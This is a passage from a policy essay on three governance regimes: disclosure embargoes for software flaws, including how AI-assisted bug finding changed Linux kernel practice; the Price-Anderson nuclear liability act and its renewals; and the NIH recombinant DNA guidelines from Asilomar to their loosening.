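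The biggest change followed attacks in July 2025 on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Hackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency that maintains nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers and investigated whether a partner had leaked the flaws. It never publicly confirmed a leak, and its spokesman said there were "multiple working theories", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

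Microsoft nevertheless stopped sending demonstration code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. China has required this within 48 hours since 2021, and the programme had at least a dozen Chinese members. Affected members would get a general written description when the patch came out, instead of details at least a day before. Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reported the same restrictions. Microsoft's current terms include a tier that gets general information six hours before the patch, and reserve the 24-hour tier for partners not subject to such laws.

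This rule restricts companies that may have done nothing wrong and delays protection for their customers. But a company can't promise Microsoft secrecy if the law requires it to tell its government. Expelling members after a leak, as Microsoft did in 2012, doesn't help people attackers have already hacked.

### Meltdown and Spectre: seven months of secrecy

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in processors from several makers, and they affected most of the world's computers. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, told Intel, AMD and Arm about them on 1 June 2017. Operating-system makers and large cloud companies joined the work over the following months. The group planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but moved the date to 3 January after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux and reporters began writing about them. The embargo lasted 216 days, more than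 15 times the linux-distros cap.

No published rules determined who could join. The chip makers and their partners told the companies whose help they thought they needed, which favoured the largest. The team behind FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard in late December, but the developers of OpenBSD, a similar system, got no notice. Their leader, Theo de Raadt, complained that only "Tier-1 companies" had received advance information. Several smaller cloud providers learned of the flaws when the public did and set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do.

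Intel did not tell the US government's computer emergency team either. It later explained to members of Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. CERT/CC was also outside the group, and its first public notice advised people to replace their processors. It soon advised them to install updates instead.

At a Senate hearing in July 2018, Bill Nelson and other senators objected that Intel had reportedly told Chinese companies about the flaws before it told the US government, which meant China's government might have learned of them first. Intel had a practical reason to tell large computer makers in any country, since they had to distribute the fixes, but that does not explain why it left out the agency responsible for warning other US agencies.

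The embargo's length is easier to defend than the choice of members. The companies had to change how operating systems manage memory and then test the changes on a very wide range of machines, which they could hardly have done in two weeks. The secret also held for most of the seven months. But a long embargo among competitors gives insiders more time to prepare their products while smaller rivals know nothing, so it needs better membership rules than a short one.

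### Deadlines, and whether they speed up patches

Project Zero had made an exception for Meltdown and Spectre. It normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC does much the same after 45 days. Since 2021, Project Zero has waited another 30 days if the maker issues a patch within the 90 days, so that users have time to install it. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days, with three more in some cases, according to the security company Penligent.

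In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the start of an embargo as well as the end. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the company or project responsible, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out. It gives no technical details. The team wanted to help companies that build products from other people's software, which often do not hear about a fix until long after it exists. A product name alone saves attackers little work on a large program, though it might tell them where to look. The announcement also lets outsiders see that a flaw is being kept secret and when the secrecy should end, which nobody outside the Meltdown group could do in 2017.

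*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known evidence that publication speeds up patching. It uses records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company behind Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to arrive at any given moment. For example, if a secret flaw had a 2% chance of being patched each day, publication would raise that to about 5% and cut the average wait from 50 days to 20. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

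The flaws that became public early were not chosen at random, so they may differ from the rest in ways that also affect how fast vendors work. The study also measured how quickly vendors issued patches, which is only part of what matters to users. A customer could be worse off with a patch that takes 20 days while attackers know about the flaw than with one that takes 50 days while they don't. The result supports a deadline, which puts pressure on the vendor before the details come out, more than it supports publishing at once.

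### When many people find the same flaw

An embargo is useful only while attackers don't know about the flaw. If there is a 2% chance each day that someone else finds it, the chance that someone does so within 14 days is about 25%. If the daily chance is 20%, the 14-day chance is about 96%. In 2026, developers who maintain widely used open-source software began to argue that AI had moved the daily chance for many flaws from the lower figure towards the higher one.

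In April, Jeremy Stanley wrote on oss-security of being tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw an AI had found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, reported that different groups were reporting the same flaw to the Linux developers within days of each other. Kroah-Hartman had objected to the BIND forum 25 years earlier. In the same discussion, Lang (2026), of the Linux company Red Hat, also described experience with duplicate reports.

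A coordinator for several large projects wrote, in a message archived by Openwall (2026), that handling the large number of reports in private was causing more accidental leaks before fixes were ready. These projects already limited embargoes to 90 days.

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, then changed their rules. Anyone who uses AI to find a bug must now treat it as public, according to the kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. The security team had seen several researchers find the same bug, often on the same day. Anyone reporting such a bug should still withhold the code that triggers it unless the maintainers ask for it. For other flaws, the team may delay a finished fix by seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. It does not sign non-disclosure agreements.

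In LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*, Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, gave another reason, which is that secrecy increases the duplication because people who report to a private list cannot see each other's reports. By late May, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed developers of BIND and two other name-server programs among those who seemed to agree.

Embargoes on kernel flaws were also failing for an older reason. Developers often publish a fix without mentioning that it concerns security, and tell only a closed list why it matters. On 7 May, linux-distros received a report of a serious kernel flaw called Dirty Frag, with a planned embargo of five days. The embargo lasted about four hours, because an outsider noticed the public fix, understood what it meant and said so (Kaufman 2026, *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*). A week later, another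 kernel embargo, planned to last until 20 May, ended in under three and a half hours.

Jericho (2026) concludes in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* that a kernel flaw affects too many vendors for a fully coordinated release. Records from linux-distros suggest the title is overstated. Members handled 22 embargoed reports in October 2026, up from three in January, and the median embargo in October was still five days. ISC has also reached the opposite commercial conclusion to the kernel developers, and now cites the speed at which AI finds flaws as a reason to buy its early warnings.

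Duplicate reports do not prove that attackers have found the same flaws, since most people who report flaws are trying to get them fixed. But attackers can use the same public tools and have no reason to report what they find. The argument for giving up secrecy is weaker for flaws that only a restricted model can find, which may include some of Project Glasswing's discoveries. Those flaws could stay secret longer, until a comparable model becomes widely available.

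## Nuclear liability: a ten-year law renewed ever since

In 1957 the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what the nuclear industry would have to pay after a reactor accident and promised government money to cover most of that amount. The act had a ten-year term, and its latest renewal runs to the end of 2065. Insurers had formed pools in 1956 to share the risk. The successor to those pools is now the only American supplier of the liability insurance that owners of large reactors buy to comply with the act.

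### A risk too large for one insurer

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, and they soon began asking insurers for $50 million to $100 million of liability cover. According to *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an actuarial paper from the period, a $10 million policy was then a major undertaking, and the whole market, American and foreign, could probably offer no more than $20 million for any one risk.

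Reactors were hard to insure for reasons beyond the size of a possible loss. A car insurer sets prices from many past crashes and spreads its losses over many drivers, but a reactor insurer in the 1950s would have had a handful of customers, no accident record and a small chance of one enormous loss.

Insurers responded by forming pools, in which each company takes a fixed share of every policy. The largest liability pool, the Nuclear Energy Liability Insurance Association, began in 1956 with 138 members and could cover $46.5 million per risk. Together with a pool of mutual insurers, it could cover $60 million, four times the most any other American industry had been able to buy. A company with a 1% share of a $60 million policy could lose no more than $600,000.

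### The bargain of 1957

Utilities and equipment makers still told Congress that they would probably stay out of nuclear power unless someone limited their liability. Under the Act, which became law on 2 September 1957, a reactor owner's insurers would pay the first $60 million of claims and the government would pay the next $500 million. Nobody in the industry owed anything beyond that $560 million, worth about $5 billion in 2019 money. The cover also protected designers and suppliers, so victims could claim from the plant's operator without working out whose part had failed.

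Lawmakers saw this as short-term protection for an "infant industry", the economist Anthony Heyes wrote in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* (Regulation, 2002). Congress expected government backing to become unnecessary eventually, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

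Private insurers did not take on more of the risk as they gained experience, because they needed a record of losses to price it and American reactors have had only one major accident. More than 60 years after they started, insurers told the NRC that they still set premiums mainly by judgement. The most coverage they offered per site in 2019 was $450 million, less than the $60 million policy of 1957, which was worth $546 million in 2019 money.

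### Six renewals

| Year of law | New reactors covered until | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1967 | $60 million of insurance, then $500 million from the government |
| 1965 | August 1977 | Government's share falls as private insurance grows |
| 1975 | August 1987 | After an accident, owners pay up to $5 million per large reactor |
| 1988 | 2002 | That charge rises to $63 million |
| 2003 | End of 2003 | |
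| 2005 | 2025 | The charge rises to $95.8 million |
| 2024 | End of 2065 | |

In 1965 the insurers planned to offer more than $60 million in coverage, and Congress agreed to cut the government's share by a dollar for each dollar the insurers added. A year later, Congress made it easier for victims to claim after a serious release of radiation by requiring companies to give up most of their legal defences. Victims would need to prove only their injury or damage, what it cost them and that the release caused it.

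The 1975 renewal shifted the burden from taxpayers to reactor owners. If an accident cost more than the plant's insurance could pay, the owner of every large reactor would contribute up to $5 million per reactor. These *retrospective premiums* cost owners very little until an accident happens. Each new large reactor reduced the government's share by $5 million. In November 1982 the 80th large reactor received its licence, and 80 charges of $5 million plus $160 million of insurance covered the full $560 million. The government no longer had to pay anything for these reactors, though it still backs smaller ones and those at universities.

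The cap stayed at $560 million for 25 years, while inflation reduced its value by about 70%. After 1982 it rose with the fund, and in 1988 Congress raised it to about $7 billion by increasing the charge on owners. The new charge was a compromise between providing more for victims and avoiding too great a burden on the industry.

By the next round of renewals, the dispute was over whether an established industry still needed this help. Vice President Dick Cheney said that without renewal, "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants". Heyes replied that this might be true but did not by itself justify renewal, because supporters also had to show that the plants were worth building and explain why private investors would not build them unaided. The consumer group Public Citizen listed the 2005 extension among the energy bill's "giveaways to the mature, wealthy industry".

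For the most recent renewal, the draft by Arceneaux and colleagues recommended extending the Act by ten years, so that Congress could review it again as old reactors closed and new designs appeared. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2021) said in its letter sending Congress the final report that it was recommending "only modest changes". Congress then extended the Act by 40 years.

### Why expiry made so little difference

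The Act has lapsed three times. The 1975 extension ran out on 1 August 1987, and Congress did not pass the next one until 20 August 1988. It lapsed again before the renewal of February 2003, and a third time from January 2004 to August 2005.

The system survived these lapses because the deadline applies only to new reactors, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains. Reactors that already have cover keep it, so letting the law expire would hurt companies hoping to build new ones. Expiry was therefore a much weaker threat to the industry than the phrase "ten-year law" suggests.

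Still, the big increases in what owners would have to pay came in the renewals of 1975 and 1988, which supports Gersen's argument that an end date makes firms deal with lawmakers again. Congress can amend the Act before 2065, but no deadline will prompt it to do so.

Renewal also had organised support and little visible cost. Industry witnesses made much the same case for limited liability in 1957, 1965, 1985 and 2005. The Act also covers contractors at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2021), the industry's trade association, warned that contractors would be much less likely to take such work without the Act. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress there was no "equivalent and adequate alternative".

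A treaty has since made the law harder to drop. In 2008 the United States ratified an international convention on compensation for nuclear damage, which took effect in 2015. Arceneaux and colleagues note that letting the Act lapse without a similar law to replace it would be inconsistent with that commitment.

### Two accidents under the present rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that in July 2025 each site had $500 million of insurance and 95 reactors were in the shared fund. Their owners could owe up to about $158 million per reactor for one accident, plus a 5% surcharge if that was not enough. The table applies these rules to an accident that causes $10 billion of damage to the public and to one that causes $30 billion.

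| Who pays | $10 billion accident | $30 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The site's insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all 95 reactors | $9.5 billion ($100 million per reactor) | $15.0 billion ($158 million per reactor) |
| The same owners, through the surcharge | Nothing | $0.75 billion ($7.9 million per reactor) |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | Nothing | $13.7 billion |

In the smaller accident, a company with ten reactors would owe $1 billion, or $100 million per reactor, even if its own plants had run perfectly. The law limits how much of this it must pay each year. In 2020 the yearly limit was $20.5 million per reactor, out of a maximum of $131 million. The same proportion today would be about $25 million a year, so paying the $100 million would take roughly four years.

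The fund runs out at about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress has committed to considering further relief but has not promised to pay every claim. The cost of a severe accident could realistically exceed the fund. In applications to renew their licences, reactor owners estimated the off-site cost of their worst accidents at $6 billion to $57 billion. The damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan exceeded $200 billion.

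The only major American test involved far smaller sums. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurers paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, out of $140 million available, so other reactor owners paid nothing. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

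### The only pool left

In the 1970s, the largest liability pool merged with its sister pool for property insurance and became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). It is now the only pool that writes nuclear liability insurance in the United States. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

The law requires the owner of a large reactor to have as much financial protection as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. Unlike the OSHA rules that once named UL, it does not name ANI, and owners may provide the protection in other ways. They have always bought insurance, however, and ANI sells all of it. ANI also administers the shared fund. In WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), an ANI representative says the pool exists primarily to meet the Act's requirements.

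ANI bases each premium on the reactor's type, size, containment, location and operating record, including radiation releases and dealings with regulators. Plants with worse records pay more. MapQuest's business directory entry *American Nuclear Insurers* also lists on-site inspections and hazard monitoring among ANI's services. But the NRC decides whether a reactor is safe enough to run, so ANI has less say over safety than UL had over electrical goods.

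A rival pool would struggle because there are so few customers. The average site paid about $1.5 million in premiums in 2025, so some 55 sites would bring in about $83 million a year. One full payout of $500 million would use up six years of the whole industry's premiums, or twelve years of premiums for a competitor that won half the sites. A rival would also need insurers willing to take the risk, many of which already belong to ANI.

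ANI does not appear to have used this position to overcharge. It puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve for claims and, after ten years, refunds what it does not need. By 2018 it had returned $782 million, or 62% of the reserve premiums paid from 1957 to 2008. It also kept selling cover in the mid-1980s, when many other businesses could not buy liability insurance at almost any price.

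The most likely alternative is insurance run by the reactor owners. ANI stopped selling property insurance directly to nuclear plants in the late 1990s, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, took over. The mutual also carried 27% of the risk on ANI's liability policies in 2019. Plants still have no choice of supplier, because the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged site, and the mutual is now the only company providing it.

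### The cap in court

In the 1970s Duke Power was building a nuclear plant in North Carolina and another in South Carolina. An environmental group, a labour union and 40 nearby residents sued the company and the NRC, arguing that the cap on liability was unconstitutional. A federal district court agreed in March 1977. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), the court held that the cap allowed the destruction of property without compensation and irrationally placed the cost of accidents on a few citizens.

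The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling and upheld the cap on 26 June 1978 in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* At the time, the owners of 63 reactors would have paid $315 million of the $560 million, insurers $140 million and the government $105 million. The Court considered the cap a rational way to encourage private nuclear power. It also thought a guaranteed fund, with no need to prove fault, was a fair substitute for suing a company that might run out of money.

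To bring the case, the residents had to show that the Act harmed them. They did so by arguing that the plants would probably not be built without it, as the industry had been telling Congress since 1957. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978) described the Court as getting past the usual limits on who may sue in order to uphold the Act.

### How large is the subsidy?

The cap saves reactor owners the cost of insuring against damage above it. The Congressional Budget Office defines this subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the cap. Nobody sells full cover, so economists have to estimate its price.

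Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the expected damage above the liability cap from insurance premiums and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. The premiums, for the first $160 million of cover, indicated what insurers expected to lose on smaller accidents. They fitted a curve to both and put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and $22 million after the 1988 changes.

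Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on that article, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce the $22 million to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million. Heyes later said he did not think the corrected figure was any closer to the truth. Both estimates assume that insurers know the real odds of a disaster and price their policies accordingly, and Heyes thought nobody knew those odds. ANI's account of setting premiums by judgement supports his view.

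The expected uncovered damage depends heavily on those odds. Suppose an accident would cause $50 billion of damage, about $33.7 billion of it above today's cap. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the expected uncovered damage is about $337,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it is about $33.7 million a year.

Official estimates of the subsidy also differ widely. Grist reports that the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, put it at about $30 million per reactor per year in 1991 dollars. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the subsidy was probably less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

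The liability cap is certainly a subsidy, although its size is very uncertain. Some defenders deny this, and Rothwell later concluded that there had been "no direct subsidy", in a passage quoted by the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. The government has not had to pay for an accident above the cap. But Heyes points out that if someone else agreed to pay for your car crashes, you would save on insurance even in years when you did not crash.

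The cap may also weaken an owner's reason to prevent the worst accidents, since the owner pays nothing for damage above it. Heyes acknowledges that an owner would still lose a great deal, including its plant and its reputation, and that regulators limit how far it can cut corners. The shared charges also give owners a reason to care about safety at each other's plants.

### Would victims do better without the Act?

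The best argument for the Act is that unlimited liability is worth little if the company responsible cannot pay. Brown (2021), writing for a group of energy contractors, says Congress feared a large accident would bankrupt the company and leave victims without compensation. If an accident caused $10 billion of damage and the plant's owner had $3 billion in assets and insurance, victims without the Act could win every case and still collect only 30% of what they were owed. Under the Act, the owners of other reactors would make up the difference.

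The American fund is also large by international standards. In the comparison by Arceneaux and colleagues, $13.4 billion was available from non-government sources in the United States, more than in the next ten countries combined. Germany came second with $2.8 billion. China, which was building reactors faster than any other country, required only $48 million.

Critics reply that the headline figure overstates the fund's strength. Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, points out that owners would pay over about six years, so the money is worth less than the same sum paid at once, and that the fund shrinks as reactors close. In January 2026 the free-market institute AIER (2026) called on Congress to repeal the Act and leave safety and insurance to private companies.

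The defence is stronger for the fund than for the cap. Congress could keep the compulsory insurance and shared charges but require whichever company was responsible for an accident to pay the rest, up to everything it owned. In the $30 billion accident, victims could then pursue that company's assets for the missing $13.7 billion. Insurers object that suppliers facing unlimited liability would want their own cover, leaving less insurance for plant operators. That is a reason to protect suppliers, but a law could do so without capping what the operator owes.

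## Recombinant DNA: controls that were loosened and then wound down

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists around the world to stop certain genetic experiments until someone had assessed the danger. Within two years the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, had strict rules for such work. By 1981 it had exempted the most common kind of experiment. The committee that advised NIH on the rules lasted much longer than most of the restrictions, because it began advising on gene therapy too. Scientists and NIH ran this arrangement, and companies later joined voluntarily.

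### The 1974 pause

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. In a typical experiment, a scientist cuts open a *plasmid*, a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, adds a piece of DNA from another organism and puts the loop back into a bacterium. When the bacterium divides, it copies the added piece too. The method lets scientists study single genes and make bacteria produce proteins such as human insulin.

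The usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), many strains of which live in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Berg postponed that part of the work after a microbiologist phoned him to object, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson was NIH's director when it issued its rules.

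By the summer of 1973, a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different species. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the academy gave the task to Berg. He and six colleagues met for a day in April 1974 and drafted a letter, which four more scientists later signed.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the letter by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. It acknowledged that the concern rested on "potential rather than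 demonstrated risk".

They had no power to enforce any of this, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists "universally observed" the pause. The seven-month pause was probably easier to obey because it covered only some experiments and a meeting to reconsider it was just months away.

### Asilomar

About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the final list. Sixteen journalists also came, after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

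Much of the argument was over how strictly to contain each type of experiment. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers warned about negligence suits and said the government would insist on a role. Fredrickson thought this made the scientists more determined to agree on rules of their own.

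The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should resume "with appropriate safeguards", and only four or five opposed the statement as a whole. James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, were among them. Watson wanted the pause to end without such detailed restrictions, and Cohen objected to approving wording he had not seen. The day after the conference, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held its first meeting and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

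The group Science for the People had sent the conference an open letter doubting that molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". The group wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Talbot writes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that NIH's committee began with 14 members, all scientists.

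This was a fair complaint, since people who wanted to do the experiments were deciding how dangerous the experiments were. The rules they wrote nonetheless turned out stricter than later evidence justified. Leaving the public out still led to several years of hostile hearings, town meetings and draft laws, and NIH had to add outsiders to the process anyway.

### Matching the controls to the risk

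NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They applied to its own laboratories and to its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976), who could lose their funding for breaking them. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped organise Asilomar, wrote in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) that NIH set the controls high at first because all estimates of the danger were speculative. She added that NIH would review the controls at least once a year and change them only when it had substantial new information.

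The guidelines combined physical containment (P), which kept organisms inside the laboratory, with biological containment (EK), which made them unlikely to survive or spread if they got out.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary laboratory and standard good practice |
| P2 | Limited access, and safety cabinets for work that produces a lot of spray |
| P3 | Controlled access, air that flows into the laboratory, and safety cabinets for all open work |
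| P4 | Isolated facility with airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the gut |
| EK2 | K-12 or its plasmid altered to survive very poorly outside the laboratory, with laboratory tests to prove it |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals |

Each experiment with *E. coli* needed one level of each kind, so that one barrier could make up for a failure in the other. Suppose bacteria escape in one experiment in 1,000, and an escaped batch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving and spreading. If the two chances are independent, both failures would happen in one experiment in 10 million.

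Five classes of experiment were temporarily banned at any level of containment. They included work with DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, making genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, and releasing altered organisms into the environment. Scientists needed an exception from the committee to grow more than ten litres of bacteria whose added DNA was known to make harmful products.

Other countries could set their own rules, and the guidelines Britain published in 1976 banned no experiments outright. American companies later fell somewhat behind because of such differences. Two European groups, for example, got roughly a year's head start in cloning the hepatitis B virus while American rules prohibited the work.

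### One experiment, from 1976 to 1981

In 1976, a scientist who wanted to study a chicken gene usually started with a "shotgun" experiment. The scientist cut all of the chicken's DNA into fragments, put the mixture into *E. coli* K-12 and searched for the bacteria that had picked up the right gene. This was relatively risky because nobody knew what else was in the mixture. The required controls became less strict as the scientist learned more about the material.

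| What the scientist was using | Controls required |
|---|---|
| Mixture of chicken DNA fragments, 1976 | P3 and EK2 |
| One fragment, at least 99% pure, with evidence that it carried no harmful genes, 1976 | P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1 |
| Bacteria carrying one thoroughly studied fragment, with enough evidence that it was harmless, 1976 | P2 and EK1 |
| Any of these, from July 1981 | Exempt |

The 1976 rules therefore let scientists qualify for lighter controls by producing their own evidence, even before NIH changed any rule, but the initial requirements could still be a serious obstacle. A shotgun experiment with DNA from humans or other primates needed either P4 and EK2 or P3 and EK3. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977, so scientists could do this work only in the few P4 laboratories.

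NIH loosened the rules for experiments with the K-12 strain in stages. In January 1980 it lowered the physical requirements for some of these experiments and let many scientists notify only a local review board. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 work altogether. About 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used this strain, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982).

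### The evidence for loosening

The most important scientific finding came from a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. A working group had presented similar calculations at Asilomar, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to take them in.

NIH also paid for experiments. One series used polyoma, a virus that infects mice and causes tumours in newborn rodents. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, tested how easily the virus's DNA alone could cause an infection. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective than the whole virus. The typical infective dose of injected DNA was a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a microgram, but mice that ate at least a thousand times as much did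 not become infected. This was reassuring for laboratory workers who might accidentally swallow viral DNA, but the experiments tested only one virus, in rodents.

The historian Susan Wright has criticised how scientists planned and reported the risk experiments. Grist quotes from a planning meeting transcript that Wright studied. One participant said that using known disease organisms made more sense scientifically but went "politically in the wrong direction". Another called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". According to Grist, even the weakened bacteria the scientists chose gave some test animals tumours, yet NIH declared the research perfectly safe at a 1979 press conference. If this account is right, the tests were easier to pass than they should have been, and NIH claimed more than the results supported.

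The timing also makes it less clear that NIH loosened its controls in response to evidence. It issued its first major relaxation in December 1978, after the Falmouth meeting but before it proposed a formal plan for assessing the risks in April 1979. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated hazard. That record is useful, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened without strict containment, because many of the early experiments were done under it.

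### A procedure for changing the rules

The December 1978 revision lowered the controls for most experiments and exempted those NIH thought least hazardous. NIH had mailed its proposal to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a public hearing. It also enlarged the advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health. Each university's review board now needed at least two members from outside the university.

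The revision also let anyone propose a change to the guidelines. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting. The committee then publicly discussed the proposal and any comments, and voted. NIH published its final decision afterward. Over the next four years, NIH changed the guidelines about every three months.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower levels for most experiments, first exemptions, new procedure for revisions |
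| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some K-12 work, less reporting to NIH |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with more types of host cell, less reporting again |
| July 1981 | K-12 and a few other systems exempt |
| April 1982 | Simpler guidelines, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

The committee did not loosen the rules as far as some scientists wanted. In April 1981, before the last revision, David Baltimore, a signer of the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules compulsory and require prior review of certain experiments.

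These rules were much easier to loosen than most of the earlier arrangements, for two reasons. The hazard turned out to be smaller than the scientists had feared, and the people with the most influence over the rules were also burdened by them. A radio station with a good frequency had a reason to defend the system that kept rivals off that frequency, but a biologist gained nothing from having to work in a P3 laboratory, and neither did the university that had to build one.

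The procedure's success is therefore weak evidence that the committee would have tightened the rules if the findings had been bad. The committee did once turn down an application that failed to mention that the source of the DNA could make a potent nerve toxin, which a member happened to know. But refusing one experiment is far easier than closing down work in thousands of laboratories after careers and companies have come to depend on it.

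### Weapons and ethics

The guidelines aimed to prevent accidents and did not address deliberate misuse. In June 1982 the committee voted against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because it judged that a 1972 international convention already prohibited such weapons and was broad enough to cover the new methods.

Adding the ban would have had almost no drawbacks. It could not have bound another country or a secret military programme, so the omission may have made little practical difference. But the Defense Department had said it would apply the guidelines to its grantees, and a ban would have given a civilian committee some grounds to question those grantees' work.

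The guidelines also avoided the question of whether people should alter human genes. This omission was easier to defend in 1976, when nobody could safely alter human genes and scientists urgently needed laboratory rules. But it meant that molecular biologists had defined the problem as one of safety before anyone else had much chance to define it differently.

### Companies and towns

NIH had no legal power over companies that took none of its money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and several would have extended controls to private research, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In May 1979 the advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favor of compulsory rules for everyone. The government instead added a voluntary scheme for companies in January 1980.

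Companies could register experiments, ask NIH to check their local review boards and submit plans to grow more than ten litres of bacteria. Fifty-one companies had registered their boards by 1983. NIH approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone and interferon through this scheme. Companies had good reasons to take part. Refusal might have revived the bills in Congress, and if an accident led to a lawsuit, a court could have treated the guidelines as the normal standard of care.

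The committee was therefore a gatekeeper for universities through their funding, and for companies only as long as they found its approval useful. In 1980 Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because NIH seemed to endorse projects it had no authority to control. The committee also had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981, although it had been reviewing companies' production plans since September 1979.

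Some local governments made the rules compulsory for everyone. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under NIH's guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977. This is some evidence that non-specialists could handle the decision, though the board relied heavily on rules that specialists had written.

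### Gene therapy: a second task

As laboratory work needed less supervision, the committee turned to gene therapy, which treats disease by putting new genetic material into a patient's cells. One of the main items at its February 1990 meeting was an experiment that put a marker gene into cancer patients. In June 1994 it deferred a trial of a melanoma vaccine because the researchers had not done enough safety testing or shown that the vaccine had a biological effect (NIH (1995)).

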